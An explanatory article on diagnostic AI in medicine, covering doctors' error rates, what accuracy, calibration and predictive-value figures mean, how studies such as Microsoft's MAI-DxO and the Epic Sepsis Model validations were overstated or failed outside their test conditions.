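# Overestimated Diagnostic AI and Confident Errors in Medical Decision Support

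## Diagnostic AI tools and how their errors are measured

Diagnostic AI is software that uses machine learning, which fits a statistical model to large numbers of past examples, to help identify a patient's condition. It is a type of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians or patients information or advice about a diagnosis or treatment. Some diagnostic tools look for a single finding in one type of scan, while others discuss any case a user types in. Two problems recur across these tools. People come to expect more of them than they have been tested for, and some of their errors look exactly like correct answers. Both problems are hard to judge without knowing how often doctors themselves get a diagnosis wrong and what an accuracy figure measures.

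### Three kinds of tool

An image detector checks one type of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, for one finding or a short list of them. It may draw a box around a suspected fracture, or label a scan with suspected bleeding so that it moves to the top of the queue. The user is usually a radiologist or another doctor who can look at the same image. Imaging dominates the regulated market. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025, though some of those devices do other jobs, such as planning radiation therapy. The count can also include new versions of old products, and an authorisation does not show that any hospital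 uses the device.

A risk score uses entries from the health record, such as age, pulse, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses, to calculate a number, typically the probability of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the coming hours. In the simplest design, logistic regression, the software multiplies each input by a weight learned from past patients, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The score can run in the background for every patient on a ward, and the nurse or doctor may see it only when it crosses a threshold and sets off an alert.

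The third kind is the general large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers open questions. Some also accept images. Users, who may be specialists or patients at home, write or upload whatever they choose, and the model replies in prose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, a model first released in 2023, 20 published radiology cases and prompted it in three ways. It got 15 cases right when asked for a diagnosis and 16 when asked to reason step by step. When asked for the five most likely conditions in order, it put the correct one first in 13 cases and somewhere on the list in 16. With so few cases, these differences may be due to chance, but they show a source of variation that image detectors lack, since users can't rephrase the question that a fracture detector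 answers.

Toma and Yusupov (2026) complain in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that much of the public and many clinicians now take "AI" to mean simply a chatbot. They liken the narrow tool to a diagnostic test with a known error rate for one condition, and the LLM to a source of hypotheses. The comparison is fair, and it means that evidence about one kind of tool is of little use in judging the other. For example, a good trial of a retina detector is not a reason to trust a chatbot.

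### Intended use

The intended use of a tool is the task, patients, setting and users for which its makers designed and tested it. For example, software that detects collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays has no output for tumours, even if the same X-ray shows one. An unflagged image means only that the software found no collapsed lung, but a busy reader can easily assume that it rules out other problems too.

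Regulators also judge each tool for its intended use. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA as saying that its review considers whether a device's studies were diverse enough for that use. Each entry on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* has a submission number that leads to its own authorisation record. "FDA-cleared AI" therefore refers to one submission, and a company's clearance for a tool that detects bleeding in the brain is not evidence that its AI can detect skull fractures.

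Toma and Yusupov estimate that the cleared tools together cover under one percent of medicine. By their own calculation, complete coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers, with diseases split by subtype, severity, patient group and equipment. The result depends heavily on how finely one splits them, and the 1,430 authorisations come to less than one percent only at the very top of that range. Their coarser count of 4,500 to 18,750 classifiers gives 8% to 32%, though that overstates coverage, because the authorisations include repeat versions and devices that diagnose nothing. There is probably no authorised narrow tool for most conditions a patient might have, but a general LLM will still answer questions about them.

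### How doctors diagnose

Diagnosis takes place over hours or months. A doctor takes a history, examines the patient and forms a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. The doctor then revises the list as test results make conditions more or less likely, or when treatment fails.

*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who had been living independently and arrived at a Swiss hospital after two weeks of mental decline. A recent brain scan had suggested possible vascular dementia, and the emergency team decided against another. The next morning, during physiotherapy, the patient twice froze and twitched. The patient got worse over the following days, and neither a repeat scan nor a lumbar puncture revealed the cause. Then a recording of the brain's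 electrical activity pointed to epilepsy, and medication brought rapid improvement. Even a flawless scan-reading tool would have changed nothing, because the repeat scan did not show the cause. A clinician or a tool that raised epilepsy on the first day might have helped.

The case is fairly typical. Marx and colleagues found errors in 52 patients. Doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 40 of them, and ordered a needed test late or not at all in 31. General practice shows a similar spread. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of records from 21 English practices, found that problems in the consultation itself (history, examination, choice of tests) contributed to 68% of the missed opportunities, problems in following up information to 48%, and problems in performing and interpreting tests to 35%. An image detector can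 help only with the last of these. An LLM could in principle help doctors consider a diagnosis they would otherwise miss, which is one reason for the interest in LLMs.

### How often doctors are wrong

The most widely used definition of a diagnostic error, from the US National Academy of Medicine (2015), is a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Estimates of how often these errors occur vary with the methods researchers use to find them.

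*Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) collects error rates for the main settings of US care: 7.2% of hospital inpatients (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 9.8), 5.2% of emergency patients (3.6 to 8.0) and 6.3% in primary care (6.1 to 6.5). The inpatient figure comes from one academic hospital in Boston and counts only harmful errors. Marx and colleagues found a rate of 15% (11.6 to 19.1) among 347 patients on general medical wards in five Swiss hospitals. They also counted harmless errors, but that explains only part of the difference, since harmful errors alone affected 43 patients, or about 12%. They suggest that a broader definition and a larger share of patients with psychiatric or cognitive disorders explain some of the rest. The English review found a missed opportunity in 4.3% of 2,057 consultations (3.6 to 5.2).

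All of these figures come from doctors reviewing records after the event, and reviewers disagree. The two Swiss reviewers independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and they identified most of the 52 by discussing cases on which they had first disagreed. Hindsight raises the count because a diagnosis looks obvious once it is known, while sparse records lower it. Newman-Toker cites a pair of studies at the same two hospitals in which researchers who followed emergency patients forward, with telephone calls, found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as researchers who reviewed charts. He adds that most studies barely count false positives, in which a patient is diagnosed with and treated for a disease they don't have. National totals are even less reliable. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) points out that a much-quoted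 US figure of over 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency patients was extrapolated from four small studies, none of them American.

Some researchers count changed diagnoses and avoid calling them errors. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients from a Swiss emergency department to the ward and found a substantial discrepancy in 10.1%. They excluded changes where nobody could reasonably have identified the later diagnosis at the start. However, the discharge diagnosis they used for comparison can itself be wrong.

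A reasonable estimate is that doctors misdiagnose between 1 in 25 and 1 in 7 patients, depending on the setting and the definition. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* gives a similar upper figure of up to 15% of diagnoses. But an average is a poor benchmark for an AI system, because doctors' error rates vary with the condition and its symptoms. According to Newman-Toker, emergency doctors misdiagnose stroke about 11 times as often as heart attack, and they misdiagnose strokes that present as dizziness about 14 times as often as those that present as weakness. An AI system that errs on 10% of a set of cases could therefore be far better or far worse than doctors, and the only way to find out is to give doctors the same cases with the same information.

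### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Most tools compute a score and flag patients whose score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the tool flags more ill patients and also more healthy ones.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a model's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a model that gave every ill patient a risk of 2% and every healthy patient a risk of 1% would have an AUC of 1, but a doctor who took those percentages as the patients' actual risks would send all of them home.

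Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the disease. Researchers often summarize the mismatch as a single number, the calibration error. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful tool either. In a clinic where a fifth of patients are ill, a model that assigned everyone a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

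A doctor cannot tell from these figures alone how likely an alarm is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. Suppose 1,000 patients take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The disease might be present in 20% of them in a specialist clinic, but in only 1% in a screening programme for people without symptoms.

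| | Clinic (20% ill) | Screening (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 10 |
| True alarms | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

Both columns describe the same software. A doctor who believes its alarm will be right about two times in three in the clinic, but only one time in twelve in the screening programme.

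This test flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine. In the clinic, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4. In screening, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 9 to 99. For an alarm in screening to be as reliable as one in the clinic, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.6%. Screening would usually perform even worse than this example suggests, because the example holds sensitivity fixed, while early disease in people without symptoms is usually harder to detect.

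Toma and Yusupov describe a similar pneumonia detector and argue that a doctor cannot tell from population figures whether the alarm for a particular patient is true or false. This is strictly correct, but as they accept, a doctor who also knows the prevalence can calculate the probability that the alarm is true, and most medical decisions rest on probabilities. The practical danger is that the alarm usually looks the same on the screen whether that probability is 8% or 69%.

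### Errors that show and errors that do not

Users can catch some errors from what they already see or know. If a detector flags a pacemaker, the radiologist sees that it is a pacemaker and moves on. If an LLM recommends a prostate examination for a woman, the user knows not to book one. These errors waste users' time and frustrate them.

A confident error looks like a correct output. When an image detector misses a fracture, it returns the same unmarked image as it would for a healthy bone. A sepsis risk score of 4% looks the same whether or not the patient is about to develop sepsis. An LLM's error comes with an explanation, and Spitzer and colleagues note that these models tend to produce explanations that sound convincing but contain mistakes. A radiologist with the scan open may notice an error that a patient reading a chatbot's summary cannot. Automation bias, the tendency to follow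 automated advice against contrary evidence or to miss what the system does not flag, makes the radiologist less likely to do so.

A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident errors. When it is 95% sure, it will still be wrong one time in twenty, and nothing distinguishes those cases from the rest. Overconfidence makes such errors more common than the user has been led to expect.

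Doctors make confident errors too. Marx and colleagues found that in half of the patients with an error, the team had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis. But a doctor's doubts carry some information. In a study by Ackfeld and colleagues, physicians rated the difficulty of each diagnosis on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with 42% higher odds that the diagnosis would later change. The signal is modest and comes from one hospital, where five physicians supplied half the cases, but a colleague can ask about a doctor's doubts and act on the answer.

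Diagnostic software does not always come with a way to catch its errors, and a second program may not provide one. Toma and Yusupov report a test in which five leading LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the same head CT scan. One misidentified a stroke caused by a blocked vessel as a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain, a mistake that could deny a patient clot-dissolving treatment. Each model then graded all five readings, but their interpretations of the scan conflicted. One described fresh damage with swelling, while another described an old injury with shrinkage. The test used a single scan, and newer models have since appeared.

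## How test scores turn into inflated expectations

Inflated beliefs about diagnostic AI usually start from a real result. Researchers test a system on cases they selected, compare it with doctors working under unusual restrictions, and sum up the outcome in one number. News reports repeat the number without describing the test conditions. A hospital then buys the system, or a patient consults it, for work the test did not cover.

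### Hinton's forecast and Watson for Oncology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected, and that the argument seemed compelling. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had recently become known for recognising images, and radiologists diagnose from images.

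The ten years are now up. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The article also cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

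Staffing and pay show how badly the advice to stop training radiologists would have turned out, though they don't prove that radiologists still read images better than software does, since hospitals could be hiring for other reasons. Hinton had predicted the fate of a whole profession from success at one task, and much of the help that radiologists have since had from AI has been narrower. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a radiologist, still employed at Mayo, whose AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image.

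Hinton has conceded part of this. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes his newer view that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". A hospital that believed his original forecast would have cut training posts, while one that believes the newer one would buy software and keep training radiologists.

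Hospitals paid for IBM's Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments, because of what they expected it to do. IBM sold it internationally as a way to bring a leading cancer centre's expertise to other hospitals. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. In 2017 Ross and Swetlitz, reporters at the medical news site STAT, wrote that a Danish hospital had dropped it after local doctors agreed with only about a third of its recommendations. The next year they described internal IBM documents that listed "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to those documents, the New York specialists had trained the software largely on hypothetical patients they had made up, not on real patients' records. Such training can teach software what one group of doctors would do, but it provides no evidence that patients elsewhere will do better if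 their own doctors follow the advice.

### Microsoft's 85.5%

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), King and Nori announced that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The system prompts a single LLM to play a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps a ranked list of hypotheses while another argues against the top one.

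The accompanying paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes a benchmark built from 304 detailed accounts of puzzling patients in the New England Journal of Medicine. The participant, human or machine, reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. An LLM with access to the full case file answers the questions. When a participant orders a test that the article doesn't mention, this LLM makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would reveal that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Another LLM grades the diagnosis, and software adds up what the tests would have cost. This task is harder and more realistic than picking an answer from a complete case summary.

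The comparison group was 21 physicians from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. On average they diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly, and the best of them reached 41%. Nori and colleagues had told them not to use search engines, LLMs or other online sources, and King and Nori add that the physicians had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. They worked through a text chat, were told to complete as many cases as possible, and spent 11.8 minutes on each.

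The ban on searching was reasonable, since the cases and their answers are online, but it meant that the model was compared with generalists working from memory. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that in practice such doctors would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist, and they ask whether the fair comparison for an AI system is a single physician or a whole hospital team. The study did not include a group of doctors with their usual resources, so nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain if doctors had them.

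Case selection matters at least as much. The journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive. In ordinary care doctors misdiagnose at most about one patient in seven, but these physicians got four out of five cases wrong. Their 20% accuracy therefore largely reflects how hard the cases are, and a reader who takes it for doctors' general accuracy will underestimate that accuracy by a factor of four or more.

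The set also contains no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that diagnosed every patient with something serious would rarely lose points on this set, but in general practice it would send many people for scans and biopsies they didn't need.

King and Nori write that MAI-DxO is both more accurate and more cost-effective than the physicians, but the paper tests several versions of the system, and the most accurate one is expensive.

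| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The version that scored 85.5% had diagnostic costs more than twice as high as the physicians'. The version that cost about a fifth less than the physicians scored 79.9%. Both results are impressive, but anyone who remembers "85% and cheaper" is combining two versions that Microsoft tested separately. The table also shows that o3 alone, an OpenAI model that anyone could use at the time, accounted for most of the accuracy, and that the virtual panel mainly reduced costs.

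The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for AI cover all 304. This difference does not explain the AI systems' advantage, because they tended to do better on those 56. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that, given a hard case and a source that supplies the facts they request, these models choose useful questions and reach the correct diagnosis far more often than an unaided generalist.

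Fortune (2025) wrongly reported that MAI-DxO "is trained using the standard Medical Licensing Examination". Microsoft did not train the underlying model for this system, and King and Nori mention the exam only to criticise such tests for overstating what AI can do. Their announcement included the main caveats and stated that the system was not approved for clinical use, but its title was about "medical superintelligence".

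Microsoft's later wording is more careful. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* limits the claim to "research settings" and to the physicians the company tested. The same page describes a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic to develop a healthcare model as building on this work. The results were still under external peer review the following year, when PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare* looked back on the announcement.

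### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 answers one of these objections, because part of it used ordinary hospital records. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used the text available when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor had done so, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each of these three points, o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who or what had written them, and said they couldn't tell for the great majority.

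A list counted as a success if it contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 led the better physician by 51 patients to 42 at the first stage and by 62 to 60 at the last. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. On admission, the two physicians differed by seven patients, more than o1 differed from the better of them, so a different choice of physician could have changed that result. The study included hundreds of doctors, but they took part in its other experiments, which used written cases.

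The emergency experiment also did not test any emergency doctors. Michigan Public ran NPR's story as *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), while The Public's Radio used a headline with the words "ER doctors". Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, placed the contest "in the ER". The newsletter article *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) argued that the study does not support such headlines. The objection is correct, and it also applies to the task tested, because emergency doctors mainly have to decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and whom to admit. Brodeur and colleagues make the same point among their limitations and call the experiment a proof of concept.

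An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports that the patients were a random sample of those the hospital had admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care over two weeks. This sample is much closer to ordinary practice than the New England Journal cases, but it leaves out everyone the emergency department sent home. The study therefore can't show how often o1 would have wrongly flagged a serious illness in patients who didn't have one.

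The model also depended on other people's work. By the second stage, the record included the emergency doctor's history, examination findings and reasoning about the case. The two physicians had the same text, so the comparison was fair, but neither they nor o1 had to examine anyone. In an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, argues that LLMs are good at combining information that a doctor has gathered but poor at gathering most of it themselves. He also told NPR that o1 would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

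#### One set of answers, three scores

The experiments on written cases show how much a result depends on the scoring rule. Brodeur and colleagues gave 143 New England Journal cases to o1-preview, an early release of o1. Its first suggestion was correct in 52% of them, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3%. If close or merely helpful suggestions also count, the figure is 97.9%. All three figures describe the same answers, and a headline could defensibly use any of them. The 52% is the relevant figure for a patient who asks for one diagnosis and acts on it, while the 78.3% may be relevant for a doctor who wants ideas to check.

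Brodeur and colleagues also simplify their results in the paper's own summary, where they claim that the LLM outperformed physicians "in all experiments". In one experiment, with five cases about what to do next for the patient, o1-preview's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with their usual resources. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, the medians were 97% and 74%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 41 percentage points. The model also did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous to overlook, than the physicians did. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not always find robust gains over earlier models, and name these last two tests as examples. The title of the earlier version included the word "superhuman", but the published title does not.

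A model's test score can also mislead buyers about how well doctors will perform when they use it. On those six cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The results come from an older model and a small set of cases, but they are a reason not to expect doctors who use a model to match its score.

The study still makes it much harder to argue that LLMs did well in earlier tests only because someone had tidied up the cases. It tested o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The researchers expect o1's successors to do at least as well, so the percentages may well understate what a current model would achieve on the same records. The study doesn't show whether patients benefit, and Rodman and his colleagues call for trials. Rodman thinks the most obvious use is to watch for cases in which a doctor may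 be going in the wrong direction. Arjun Manrai, another of the senior researchers, told NPR that nobody on the team thinks the findings support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say".

### Does AI get 80% of diagnoses wrong?

Seventeen days before the *Science* paper, another study seemed to show the opposite. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and o1 itself, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. It reported that failure rates for the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. The Slop, a site with AI-written articles, turned this into a claim that an AI doctor gets four out of five diagnoses wrong.

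That reading confuses the differential diagnosis with the final one. A model can produce a flawed list of possible diagnoses and still reach the right one later. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information.

The 80% failure rate also comes from a very strict scoring rule. Each question asked the model to select all the options that applied, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it would fail about 80% of such questions while judging 85% of the individual conditions correctly. The real questions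 will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows why the failure rate is so high even though the models' overall accuracy in the same study averaged between 81% and 90%.

Peter Attia, a physician who writes about medical research, draws attention to the same distinction between accuracy and the stricter failure rate. The study's main score, called PrIME-LLM, can mislead in a similar way. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. With accuracies r₁ to r₅ in order around the pentagon, the score is

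(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

If all five accuracies are the same, the score equals the accuracy squared. A model that is right 88% of the time in every area would score 0.77, close to the 0.78 of Grok 4, the leading model. So much of the wider spread that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of the new score comes from squaring. The new score ranks the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does. Anyone who takes 0.78 to mean "right 78% of the time" will underestimate the model.

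Differential diagnosis remains a weakness after these corrections. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on it was about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnosis. One of the researchers told Medical Economics that even when the final answer is right, a bad list of possible diagnoses can lead to unnecessary tests or delay a stroke patient's care by an hour. Differential diagnosis was also by far the worst area when the team gave the same questions to an earlier model in 2023.

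Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model also fails if it keeps too many possibilities open. The study also wasn't designed to compare models with clinicians, so it doesn't show how many doctors would pass under the same rule.

The researchers switched off web search and did not turn on the optional reasoning settings that some models offer, so the scores may be lower than a user would get. But the cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would raise the scores.

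The two April studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Suppose a model lists the correct diagnosis along with four others, two of them implausible. The Boston graders would give this list full marks, because they checked whether the right diagnosis was among the five. Rao and colleagues would count it as a failure because of the implausible entries. The Boston rule suits a second opinion, where a doctor can easily strike out the weak suggestions. The Rao rule comes closer to what a patient at home needs, but it is harsher than necessary, because it treats one superfluous condition the same as a missed heart attack. A reader who saw only one of the headlines would expect either far too much of LLMs or far too little.

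### What exam scores leave out

Much of the optimism about LLMs in medicine comes from their exam scores. King and Nori note that within three years AI reached near-perfect scores on the US medical licensing exam and similar tests. But whoever writes an exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by deciding which facts are relevant, leaving out most of the irrelevant ones and, in a multiple-choice question, listing the correct answer among the options.

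*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested whether models still answer correctly when a question changes in a way that should make no difference to someone who understands it. The study took multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A doctor who knows that the remaining options are wrong can still get the question right. Every model tested did worse. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost about 9 percentage points, while some others lost more than 30. DeepSeek-R1 is a newer type of model, so the drop has probably shrunk since the study. Doctors might also lose some points on such an unusual format.

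Gu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), removed the scans and photographs from test questions, and leading models still answered many of them correctly. Some of these questions can be answered from the text alone, but the models also beat chance on questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read scans, because some of the points come from clues in the wording or from remembered questions.

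Even without tampering, an overall score can hide poor results on the questions that matter most. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study, gave LLMs and physicians the same exam in prenatal diagnosis. Overall, the models matched or surpassed a mid-career clinician. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on questions that involved matching related items. But on questions about a patient, which required combining the history, the stage of pregnancy and the test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. A hospital that wanted help with difficult pregnancies would learn more from that gap than from the overall score.

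## Narrow tools used outside the conditions they were tested in

A diagnostic tool can do well in a fair test and still fail in the hospital that buys it, because the patients, cameras or doctors' habits there differ from those in the test. Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on.

A risk model learns from past patients how probable a disease is, given what the record or the image shows. Sometimes only these inputs change, as when a clinic's camera takes darker pictures. Sometimes the disease becomes more or less common. In the hardest cases, the relation between the inputs and the disease also changes, for instance because a new hospital defines the disease differently.

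Even the second kind of change can make a score badly wrong. Suppose developers build a model in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, and it correctly gives one patient a 50% risk. This patient's findings raised the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, multiplying them by four. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, the same findings raise the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, a risk of about 4%. Unless someone corrects the model for its new setting, it will still report 50%. The correction takes one line of arithmetic, but it works only if the disease presents the same way and is defined the same way in both places.

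### The Epic Sepsis Model and the meaning of "sepsis"

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that rescored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUC was 0.63. The researchers also counted alerts at a score of 6 or higher, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. Per 1,000 admissions, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model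 flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised 159 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, and about one alert in eight was correct.

Doctors already knew about many of the 22 and had started treating them. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. It issued 6,971 alerts to find them, or 38 for each patient.

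Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. Epic also cited the 183 patients as people whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold argument is weak because the AUC of 0.63 covers every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on which one the researchers picked. A higher threshold would have reduced the 159 false alarms, but it could only have added to the 44 missed cases. The argument about tuning is stronger, and Epic later built local training into the model.

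Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes most of the gap to how sepsis was defined. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted every case billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong. It measured how well the model predicted billed and recognised sepsis, while hospitals that buy such a model want it to find sepsis that nobody has recognised yet.

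### How a score can copy the doctor

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so starting them raised the patient's score. If the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis some hours later, an evaluation would count the high score as a successful early warning, even though the only person the alert could have warned was the doctor who already suspected sepsis.

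A second Michigan team measured how much of the model's performance came from this loop. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes their study of 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the team used scores from the entire hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. Chance would be 50%. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the health data the model uses reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

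A score of this kind also depends on local practice. An order for a culture is a strong sign of sepsis in a hospital where doctors order one only when they are worried, but a weak sign in a hospital where they order one for every fever. A model trained in the first hospital will produce many false alarms in the second, even if the patients in both are equally ill.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients. It defines sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ damage around the time of a suspected infection.

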